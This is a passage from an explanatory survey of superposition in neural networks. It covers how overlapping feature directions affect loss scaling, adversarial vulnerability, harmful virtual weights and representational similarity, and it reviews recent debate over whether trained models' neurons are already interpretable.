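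Squared error did produce sharing in the absolute-value network and in the earlier toy model, probably because both have a ReLU at the output, which removes negative interference. The compressed-computation network has a linear decoder, so interference of either sign reaches the output. Its tendency to drop features under squared error therefore may not carry over to networks whose later layers can filter out interference.

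## What interference costs

The shared codes described in the last section left small errors in many outputs. Researchers have measured the harm from these errors as prediction loss, as vulnerability to inputs designed to mislead a network, and as connections between unrelated words that make predictions worse.

### Loss and width

Suppose a layer stores d features along directions of length 1, and only feature j is active. The reading of an absent feature i is then wrong by the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ, which adds (wᵢ · wⱼ)² to a squared-error loss. For random directions in m dimensions, this squared overlap averages 1/m, because a direction's m squared coordinates sum to 1 and each has the same average. If d is far larger than m, training can't get the average much lower, since the lower bound on total overlap from the third section is also about 1/m per pair.

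Liu, Liu and Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that this makes the loss fall as 1/m. The toy model's ReLU and negative bias can remove much of the interference, but the bias must then be about as large as a typical overlap, 1/√m. A bias of that size introduces similarly large errors into the readings of active features, so the remaining squared error is still proportional to 1/m. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss.

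They tested this in toy models with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others, and an average of one was active per input. They controlled superposition by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop the rarer features and store the others with little overlap. A modified version, which pulled each feature's vector towards length 1, made the network store every feature.

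When the network stored every feature, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/mᵃ. The fitted exponent a was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially from most common to rarest, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. When the network dropped features, most of the loss came from the dropped ones, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those were. At the same width, networks that stored every feature had lower losses than those that dropped some and kept the rest nearly orthogonal.

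The exponent stays near 1 only if the frequencies are not too uneven. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ and a is greater than about 1.5, the loss falls faster than 1/m. Liu and colleagues found this boundary by experiment and have not derived it from the model.

For language models, they treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature. A token's direction is its row in the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every token. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token's row had nonzero length, although there were far more tokens than dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, with considerable scatter.

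Liu and colleagues then fitted the formula C/mᵃ + constant, where m is the model's width, to the models' losses on four text collections. The constant, which could differ for each family and collection, accounts for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06. In those models the number of parameters grows as about m^2.52, so doubling the width takes nearly six times as many parameters.

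The evidence on overlaps comes only from the output head, but the losses come from the whole model. The rows of the head can't be used to determine how features overlap in earlier layers, where the features need not correspond to tokens. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues do not know how much of the loss comes from limited depth. They expect that part to shrink at a similar rate, so an exponent near 1 is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that overlap causes the loss.

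### How small overlaps add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, though the right answer hasn't changed. Ordinary inputs have few active features, and their interference partly cancels. An attacker can change many features at once and choose the sign of each change so that all the changes push one reading in the same direction.

Suppose a feature overlaps with 800 others, and each overlap has size 0.1. If an attacker changes each of the other features by about 0.0035, the total change has a length of about 0.1 (the square root of the sum of squares). If the sign of each change matches the sign of the overlap, the feature's reading moves by 800 × 0.0035 × 0.1, or about 0.28. Changing the feature itself by 0.1 would move the reading by only 0.1.

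In general, a change of length ε can move a linear reading by at most

ε × √(Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²),

where the sum includes feature i itself. For directions of length 1, this equals ε/√Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the feature's capacity. In the example, the sum is 1 + 800 × 0.01 = 9, so the capacity is 1/9 and the limit is 3ε. The largest squared error that an attacker can cause in a linear reading is thus proportional to 1/Cᵢ. If all features share the space equally and use it fully, 1/Cᵢ is the number of features per dimension. A negative bias protects an absent feature only until the interference exceeds it.

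Elhage and colleagues measured this effect in the toy model by allowing changes to each input of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As features became sparser and superposition formed, the model's vulnerability to these changes more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that do not involve it.

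### What happens without overlap

In that experiment, sparsity changed both the amount of superposition and the inputs. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task that let them vary the number of dimensions separately. Each input lists the evidence for d classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. This rule also gives the right answer for a changed input, which let them count an attack as successful only when it changed the network's answer but not the right one.

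The network compresses the evidence into m dimensions and then computes a score for each class, with no activation function. The features here are the classes, and wᵢ is the direction for class i. The smallest change that moves the answer from class a to class b alters the evidence for each class i in proportion to wᵢ · (w_b − w_a). If the directions are orthogonal, this product is zero for every class except a and b. If they overlap, the attack also alters the evidence for other classes. Stevinson and colleagues searched for attacks by repeatedly following the gradient of the loss, and the changes they found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with those the formula predicts.

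When m = d, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any of the sizes tested. Such a network picks the class with the most evidence, so an input change that changes its answer also changes the correct answer.

They also varied the number of classes at two fixed widths and measured accuracy under attacks of length 0.2:

| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
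|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| m = 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension can be below 100% even if no attack succeeded, because accuracy also counts inputs the network got wrong before the attack. The decline along each row may not be due to overlap alone, since adding classes also makes the task harder. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem in another control, where they forced one class's direction to stay orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged.

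The same geometry can explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Rotating all the directions leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a cycle, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

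The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and inserted a layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. They compared each attack's effect on unrelated classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 at m = 2 but only 0.16 at m = 10, where the average overlap was much smaller.

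But the attacks succeeded about as often in both cases. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% at m = 2 and 13.8% at m = 10, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Extra room at the last layer therefore changed which classes an attack affected but barely protected the network. Overlap elsewhere in the network or a weakness unrelated to superposition may explain this. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but do not claim it is necessary.

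In networks without the inserted layer, stronger weight decay had an effect similar to narrowing that layer. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Even a wide layer can therefore have overlapping class directions if training leaves most of its dimensions nearly unused.

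### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training might push features apart. It trains networks to resist attacks by adding attacked inputs, with their correct answers, to the training data. Ordinary training penalises average interference, which is low for sparse features, while adversarial training also penalises interference from combinations of features that rarely occur naturally.

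Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, adversarially trained toy models with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. Half of the training loss came from ordinary inputs and half from attacked ones. At the same activation probability, these robust models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they examined in detail, the ordinary model had twice the average interference of the robust one.

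Vulnerability depended on more than the number of features per dimension. The robust models resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest. Vulnerability also dipped when ordinary training arranged features in opposite pairs. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few small errors to combine.

Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But activations that vary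 along fewer directions are also easier to reconstruct, whether or not those directions overlap.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with another measure. They also begin with a sparse autoencoder, but count its features in a way that gives less weight to those that are rarely or weakly active:

1. Add up the activations of each autoencoder feature over many inputs, and divide by the total for all features. This gives feature i a share sᵢ.
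2. Calculate the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, which is higher when activity is spread more evenly.
3. Take F = e^H as the effective number of features, and divide it by the number of neurons to get the degree of superposition.

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an F of about 2.6. In 100 toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

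Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference. This claim is too strong, because four independent features need four dimensions for exact linear storage, no matter how uneven their activity is. F also ignores the angles between feature directions. Bereska and colleagues do recommend using F to compare networks analyzed in the same way, rather than as a literal count.

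Researchers applied adversarial training to small networks and ResNet-18 on three image datasets, and varied task difficulty and network size. In two-class tasks, the effective number of features rose to as much as twice its original value. In ten-class tasks, it fell by up to 60%. The smallest single-layer networks lost features even on easy tasks, while the largest gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times as many. The late gains disappeared when the researchers reduced the network to a quarter of its width.

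Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without spare capacity has to drop some. Some results do not fit this pattern. Moderate adversarial training sometimes raised the number of features before stronger training lowered it, and two-class networks occasionally had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

Their explanation could reconcile the two studies. Gorton and Lewis's toy model had five times as many features as dimensions, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so capacity may have been scarce in both. But the studies used different proxies on real networks, and comparing them directly would require applying both proxies to the same networks. For now, adversarial training does not look like a reliable way to separate features, because a network may become more robust without reducing its superposition.

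### Connections that make predictions worse

Overlap also affects the connections between features. The parts of a transformer read from and write to a running sum called the residual stream. If one part writes along a direction that overlaps with the direction another reads, the first influences the second even if connecting them does not help reduce the training loss.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this at Anthropic in a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They calculated its virtual weights, which are the direct effects of one part on another through the residual stream. For example, the virtual weight from an input token to an output token is the dot product of the vector the input token writes and the vector that produces the output token's score.

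There are about 16.8 million such pairs of tokens, but the two sets of vectors contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each connection independently. The layer's neurons are hard to interpret individually, so to include them, Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the neurons' combined output from 4,096 sparse features. With connections to and from these features and through attention, the expanded model had 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original.

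One of these weights matters when the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where "E" should follow the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

Turner and colleagues used two measures to identify such weights:

- Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad.
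- Helpfulness is the average change in loss when they remove the weight. It is positive if removal makes predictions worse, and negative if it makes them better.

They define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful by these standards. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, effectiveness is approximately

½w² × average of s²q(1 − q),

where s is the strength of the source and q is the probability that the model gives to the output token. The factor q(1 − q) explains why a large weight can have little effect. It is 0.25 when q is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when q is 0.0001, so the same weight is 2,500 times less effective. Other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" low after "IN". The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from the same token. It is also harmful, because any probability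 it gives to "utions" comes at the expense of tokens that could be correct.

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so the largest virtual weights are not a reliable guide to what the model has learned. Effectiveness was a better guide, because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the others. Interference in this model therefore produces many harmful connections, but training keeps their effects small.

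Removing virtual weights in order from least to most effective had these effects on held-out text:

| Share removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The original loss was about 3.4 nats, the unit for loss computed with the natural logarithm. An increase of 0.07 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 7%. Removing 99% of the weights, which would bring their number close to the original parameter count, seriously damaged the model.

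Turner and colleagues removed weights that had little effect, including some that were slightly helpful. The loss rose at every step in the table, so these results do not show that removing interference improves predictions. Removing only the harmful weights might lower the loss, but measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million weights required too much computation, even for this small model. They also could not make such changes in the original network, because altering one connection there would alter others that share the same 256 dimensions.

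Some of the harmful weights may instead be due to incomplete training. The model's loss was still falling when training ended, so further training might have corrected them without any extra width. Comparing the model with wider ones trained for longer would help to separate the two causes. The "utions" example is still good evidence that a trained language model can contain a large connection that only makes its predictions worse.

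## Whether trained networks share directions this way

The "utions" connection comes from a trained language model, but most evidence so far comes from networks whose features researchers chose in advance. In ordinary image and language models, researchers have had to look for indirect signs of superposition in single neurons, directions within a layer's activations, and weights.

Whether researchers find shared directions in a transformer can depend on whether they look at its neurons or its residual stream. The neurons sit in MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Each block reads from the residual stream, computes its neurons' activations and adds the result back to the stream. The neurons and the residual stream are separate spaces, each with its own number of dimensions, so features could overlap in the stream even if every neuron had only one meaning.

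### Signs of more features than dimensions

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2023) tested neurons in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear probes to detect more than 100 properties of text, and limited how many neurons each probe could use. If a probe using one neuron detects a property as well as a probe using many, that neuron seems to be dedicated to the property.

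In early layers, the probes needed combinations of neurons, mainly to identify compound words such as "social security". A neuron that responded to one of these compound words also responded to unrelated phrases, but several such neurons together could identify the compound word. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, though not every property followed this trend.

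A feature spread over several neurons is not necessarily in superposition, as the 45° rotation in the first section showed. The number of compound words in English is better evidence of superposition. There are far more of them than neurons in an early layer, so if the layer represents most of them, their directions must overlap.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for the directions themselves in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations to learn dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. They found that its typical direction was interpretable, and that several directions had specific effects on the output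 but matched no single neuron.

If the layer uses 4,096 features, they must overlap, because it has only 512 dimensions. But Bricken and colleagues chose the size of the dictionary, so that number isn't a count of the network's features. They took no position on whether the network is made of such features or the features are only a convenient description. Interpretability scores also warrant caution, since Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values do almost as well as normally trained ones on several common tests.

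The evidence for weights comes from the one-layer model with the "utions" connection. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues estimated that the original network's 2.9 million parameters were outnumbered by the expanded model's helpful virtual weights, even when they counted only the most effective of these. The network therefore seems to share its parameters among many useful connections. The count depends on how they divided the network into features, and they expect a better division to need fewer connections.

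### Networks with the same features can look different

Superposition also affects comparisons between networks. Researchers often judge whether two networks have learned the same things by comparing their activations on the same inputs. One common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' similarities. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

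Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated what happens when two networks store the same d features in m dimensions along unrelated random directions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the RSA score is close to the cosine similarity between the networks' two tables of dot products, WᵀW. With directions of length 1, we can estimate it as follows:

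1. Every diagonal entry is 1 in both tables, so the diagonals contribute d to the dot product of the tables.
2. The overlaps between different features have unrelated signs in the two networks, so their products cancel on average.
3. Within each table, the squared overlaps average 1/m and add up to about d²/m. The squared entries of each table therefore add up to about d + d²/m.

The score is d divided by d + d²/m, or

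m/(m + d).

For two networks that represent the same 1,000 features, this gives 0.33 if each has 500 dimensions and 0.09 if each has 100. The score can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Two networks with 500 dimensions each that share only half of their 1,000 features would score about 0.17, which is higher than the 0.09 for two networks with 100 dimensions that share all of them.

To check that the information was still there, Liu, Issa and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress and recover sparse features. Comparing one network's recovered features with the other's activations gave scores near 1, as long as the networks had enough dimensions for recovery. They then trained sparse autoencoders on existing vision and language models, including the image encoders DINO and CLIP. The learned features again matched more closely across models than the raw activations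 did.

We would expect this if these models use superposition, but the calculation assumes superposition and so can't establish it. Two networks could also store the same features at right angles but with different lengths, which would lower the score without any overlap. And networks trained on similar data may arrange their features in similar ways, which would make the score fall less than the formula predicts. The result is more useful as a warning that, although smaller models tend to agree less with other models on these measures, this alone doesn't show that they have learned different concepts.

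### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Polysemantic neurons can arise by chance as well as from lack of space. Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed this in 2023 in small autoencoders with more neurons than features, and called the effect incidental polysemanticity. At the random start of training, two features may happen to have their strongest connection to the same neuron. If training encourages sparse activations, each feature gradually concentrates on the neuron it is most strongly connected to, and the two can keep sharing it.

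Such collisions are surprisingly common, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. If 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1/1,000 chance of colliding. We should therefore expect about five collisions, even though 100 neurons would be enough to give every feature its own. Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the expected number of collisions.

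Two features that depend on the same neuron have overlapping directions, so they may meet the formal definition of superposition even though the network had enough neurons to represent them separately. Different random starting weights would have put different features together.

Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, which depends on the loss function. Suppose a network has to predict the next token from four equally likely features, A to D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is followed by its own token. The network has one neuron, which can only be on or off.

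| Neuron turns on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A | B, C or D, equally likely | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B, equally likely | C or D, equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, favours the polysemantic neuron over the monosemantic one. Under squared error, the two are equally good. The polysemantic neuron is not an example of superposition, because no decoder can tell A from B when the neuron is on. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in language models that they had trained to activate only one neuron at a time, a constraint that rules out superposition among the neurons.

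### A second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which introduced the cat-and-car neuron and the car signal that spread over dog neurons. Cammarata (2026) writes that nothing in later layers reads the car signal back from those dog neurons. That circuit was the only example of its kind in *Zoom In*, and he knows of no other published example.

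According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. This contradicts *Zoom In*, which reported looking for a shared quality and finding none.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He used architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model size and training data the same. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the new last layer to be easily interpretable. Therefore, a shortage of neurons had not forced the old ones to mix concepts.

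This experiment tests neurons in a layer where superposition may have had little benefit, because InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons and the classifier distinguishes about 1,000 classes. The result also depends on what counts as interpretable. In the absolute-value network of the fifth section, many neurons had one primary feature that caused nearly all their strongest activations, while several other features caused weaker ones. A person who looked mainly at strong activations would call such neurons interpretable.

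Results for one image classifier may not hold for others either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older classifier trained on the same kind of images. Explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand. This suggests that AlexNet spreads its features over many neurons, but it is not evidence that the features overlap, because principal components are orthogonal.

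### What neurons do in language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues examined each neuron's positive and negative activations, which they called its two poles, separately. They estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

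Cammarata thinks many of the apparent mixtures come from a neuron gradually extending its meaning. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The result looks arbitrary to anyone who has not followed the neuron through training. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

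Counting poles instead of neurons also misses one kind of sharing. The toy model's opposite pair stores two unrelated features in one dimension, but the audit would count both poles as clean because each would have one main job. Measuring how often this happens would require checking whether the two poles of the same neuron have related jobs.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9%. The weak activations, which might carry a shared code, therefore contribute little to the model's predictions on average.

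They also traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and sorted these connections into groups they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few separate modes, and some neurons were polysemantic.

Finally, they used AI agents to write descriptions of the neurons. With these descriptions, a second model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since a rough idea of the topic may be enough to pass it. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, counting only the damage that such a replacement could undo.

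*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, although the inputs seem unrelated.

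In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is hard to reconcile with heavy sharing of the kind that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in their small network, where each neuron helped to produce 10 to 12 outputs and so affected all of them whenever it was active. Lighter sharing could still go unnoticed if a neuron's vector contains one strong concept and small amounts of others.

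Shone and Dunlap also examined how the models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to that fact. So a fact can involve many neurons even if none of them combines unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used single neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

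*Media Monitor* reports that three other researchers were less convinced by Cammarata's broader claims. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

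### Steering vectors that do not add up

The studies of neurons do not challenge the linear representation hypothesis, but *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) does. Hewitt's experiments use steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behavior. If a direction represents a concept, adding more of it should strengthen that concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts.

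Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending only on how far he scales it. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

Hewitt searched for these vectors with gradient descent, so the model may not use these directions itself. He answers this objection by saying that nobody has a good definition of a natural direction. He adds that vectors found by gradient descent often steer better than those from sparse autoencoders or from differences between average activations. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but thinks researchers should not assume that they do.

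Superposition could produce both effects even if a model stores its features linearly. The toy model in the fourth section arranged six features as a hexagon in two dimensions. The directions at 0° and 120° add up to the direction at 60°, which belongs to another feature. This causes little trouble in training because the features at 0° and 120° are rarely active together, but a search for misleading sums would find this sum immediately.

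The effect of scaling could come from thresholds. If a vector overlaps strongly with feature A and weakly with feature B, adding a small amount of it may activate only A, while adding more may also activate B, and later layers may then suppress A. Hewitt's results don't show this, and the model's processing may be non-linear in other ways. Either way, a vector that steers towards a concept isn't necessarily the direction in which the model stores it.

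### What clean neurons leave untouched

The late-2026 studies by Goodfire and by Shone and Dunlap are about neurons, so they provide little evidence about whether features overlap in the residual stream. Neurons with only one meaning may even require overlap there. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions, or about 250 neurons per dimension. If the vectors they write represent more than 5,376 separate concepts, some of these concepts must overlap, even if every neuron has only one meaning.

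Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes this division. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, and gives four reasons:

1. Superposition in both places would create too much noise.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Neurons could correct some of the errors, but doing so would probably use more capacity than it saves.
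4. A method that splits a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

Only the fourth reason is a measurement on a trained model, and it tests weights. Its count would be too low if the method merged or missed any components. The other reasons are plausible but don't rule out sharing among neurons. Hänni and colleagues' construction, described in the fifth section, computed about 12 functions per neuron with an error small enough for a threshold to remove, although only three features were active at a time.

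Linsefors limits her claim to models at or close to full capacity. A model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere. Her division also fits the evidence on weights from Turner and colleagues, in which harmful connections arise because parts of the model pass information through only 256 shared dimensions.

The newer results fit less well with the earlier study of compound words in early layers, which found combinations of neurons. Both may be right. The earlier study examined which neurons respond to a phrase, while Shone and Dunlap's "John" example shows that a neuron can respond to unrelated phrases and still have a single effect. To settle the matter, someone would have to examine the outputs of the compound-word neurons too.

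### What changes in smaller models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single large model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
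|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Smaller models need fewer neurons but a larger share of those they have. In Gemma 3, the share is 37.9% in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest. Both are far greater than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference arises because the 7.8% excludes their model's shared expert, which is active on every token and whose neurons they left in place. With those neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

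Sorting tokens among experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because the neurons in an expert that receives only certain kinds of token can respond only to those kinds. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

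A larger share of active neurons in smaller models could mean that each neuron serves more features, or that each represents a broader concept. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found interpretable neurons at every size. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. A neuron for all cars is active more often than one for sports cars, so a model with broader neurons would have a larger share of them active on each input.

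The toy models of the fourth section also merged correlated features when they lacked space. Kinds of car are related in a similar way, but in the toy models' simplest setting the features are independent, so there is nothing to merge. Merging also makes sharing less useful, because the broader feature has a higher activation probability p and would interfere with others more often.

A small network may therefore have clean neurons simply because it doesn't represent fine distinctions. Its residual stream can still be crowded. The smallest Gemma 3 model has only about 58 neurons per dimension of its residual stream, compared with about 250 in the largest. But every model in the family has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, or about 410 tokens per dimension in the smallest model and 49 in the largest. In the smallest model, overlap between tokens may be a bigger problem than overlap between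 neuron outputs.

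## Training networks to give each neuron one feature

Nobody trained the language models in the previous section to have clean neurons. Other researchers have tried to produce such neurons deliberately, by changing the loss, the starting point of training or the architecture. Most of them aimed for one feature per neuron, so the price of a method can include the cost of lining features up with neurons as well as the cost of sharing less. (Adversarial training, covered in the sixth section, also changes the amount of sharing, but not in a reliable direction.)

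### A penalty on activations

Elhage and colleagues report that they can easily remove superposition from their toy models by adding an L1 penalty, λ‖h‖₁, to the loss. Here ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Removing superposition this way results in a higher loss.

The penalty favours features that lie along a single neuron's axis. A feature direction of length 1 that uses one neuron produces an activation of 1. If it uses four neurons equally, it produces four activations of 1/2, which add up to 2, so the penalty is twice as large.

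The penalty also removes weak features. Suppose an on/off feature of importance I has a neuron to itself, with weight w in both the encoder and the decoder and no bias. Whenever the feature is on, it adds

I(1 − w²)² + λw

to the loss. Dropping the feature (w = 0) adds I. Some value of w does better than that only if I is above about 0.92λ, so the network drops every feature less important than this. If the feature uses two neurons equally, the threshold rises to about 1.30λ. Features above the threshold survive but come back too weak. At I = 2λ, the best w returns about 87% of the feature's strength.

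The penalty does not discourage one kind of sharing, in which two features use the same neuron in opposite directions. When only one feature is active, the neuron's activation has size 1, just as it would if that feature had its own neuron. A ReLU in the hidden layer rules out this arrangement because its activations can't be negative.

At the end of ordinary training, slightly changing the amount of superposition should barely affect the loss, since training would otherwise have made that change already. Elhage and colleagues therefore infer that a little L1 regularization should reduce superposition at least slightly, with essentially no effect on performance. They expect that removing superposition completely from a network with a fixed number of neurons would hurt performance substantially.

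### Cleaner neurons at the same loss

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) kept the loss the same but changed which of its minima the network reached in training. In their main task, a fixed random projection first compresses 512 features into 64 numbers. Each feature is active with probability p = 1/64, so about eight are active at once. The network passes the 64 numbers through a layer of ReLU neurons, then a linear layer that tries to recover the features. Because the projection is fixed, training can't remove the superposition in the inputs, so the experiment concerns only the neurons that decode them.

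To classify the neurons, Jermyn and colleagues activated one feature at a time. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total activation across all features.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates (the size of each training step) but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. The polysemantic networks also had enough neurons to give each feature its own, so a shortage of neurons does not explain their polysemantic neurons.

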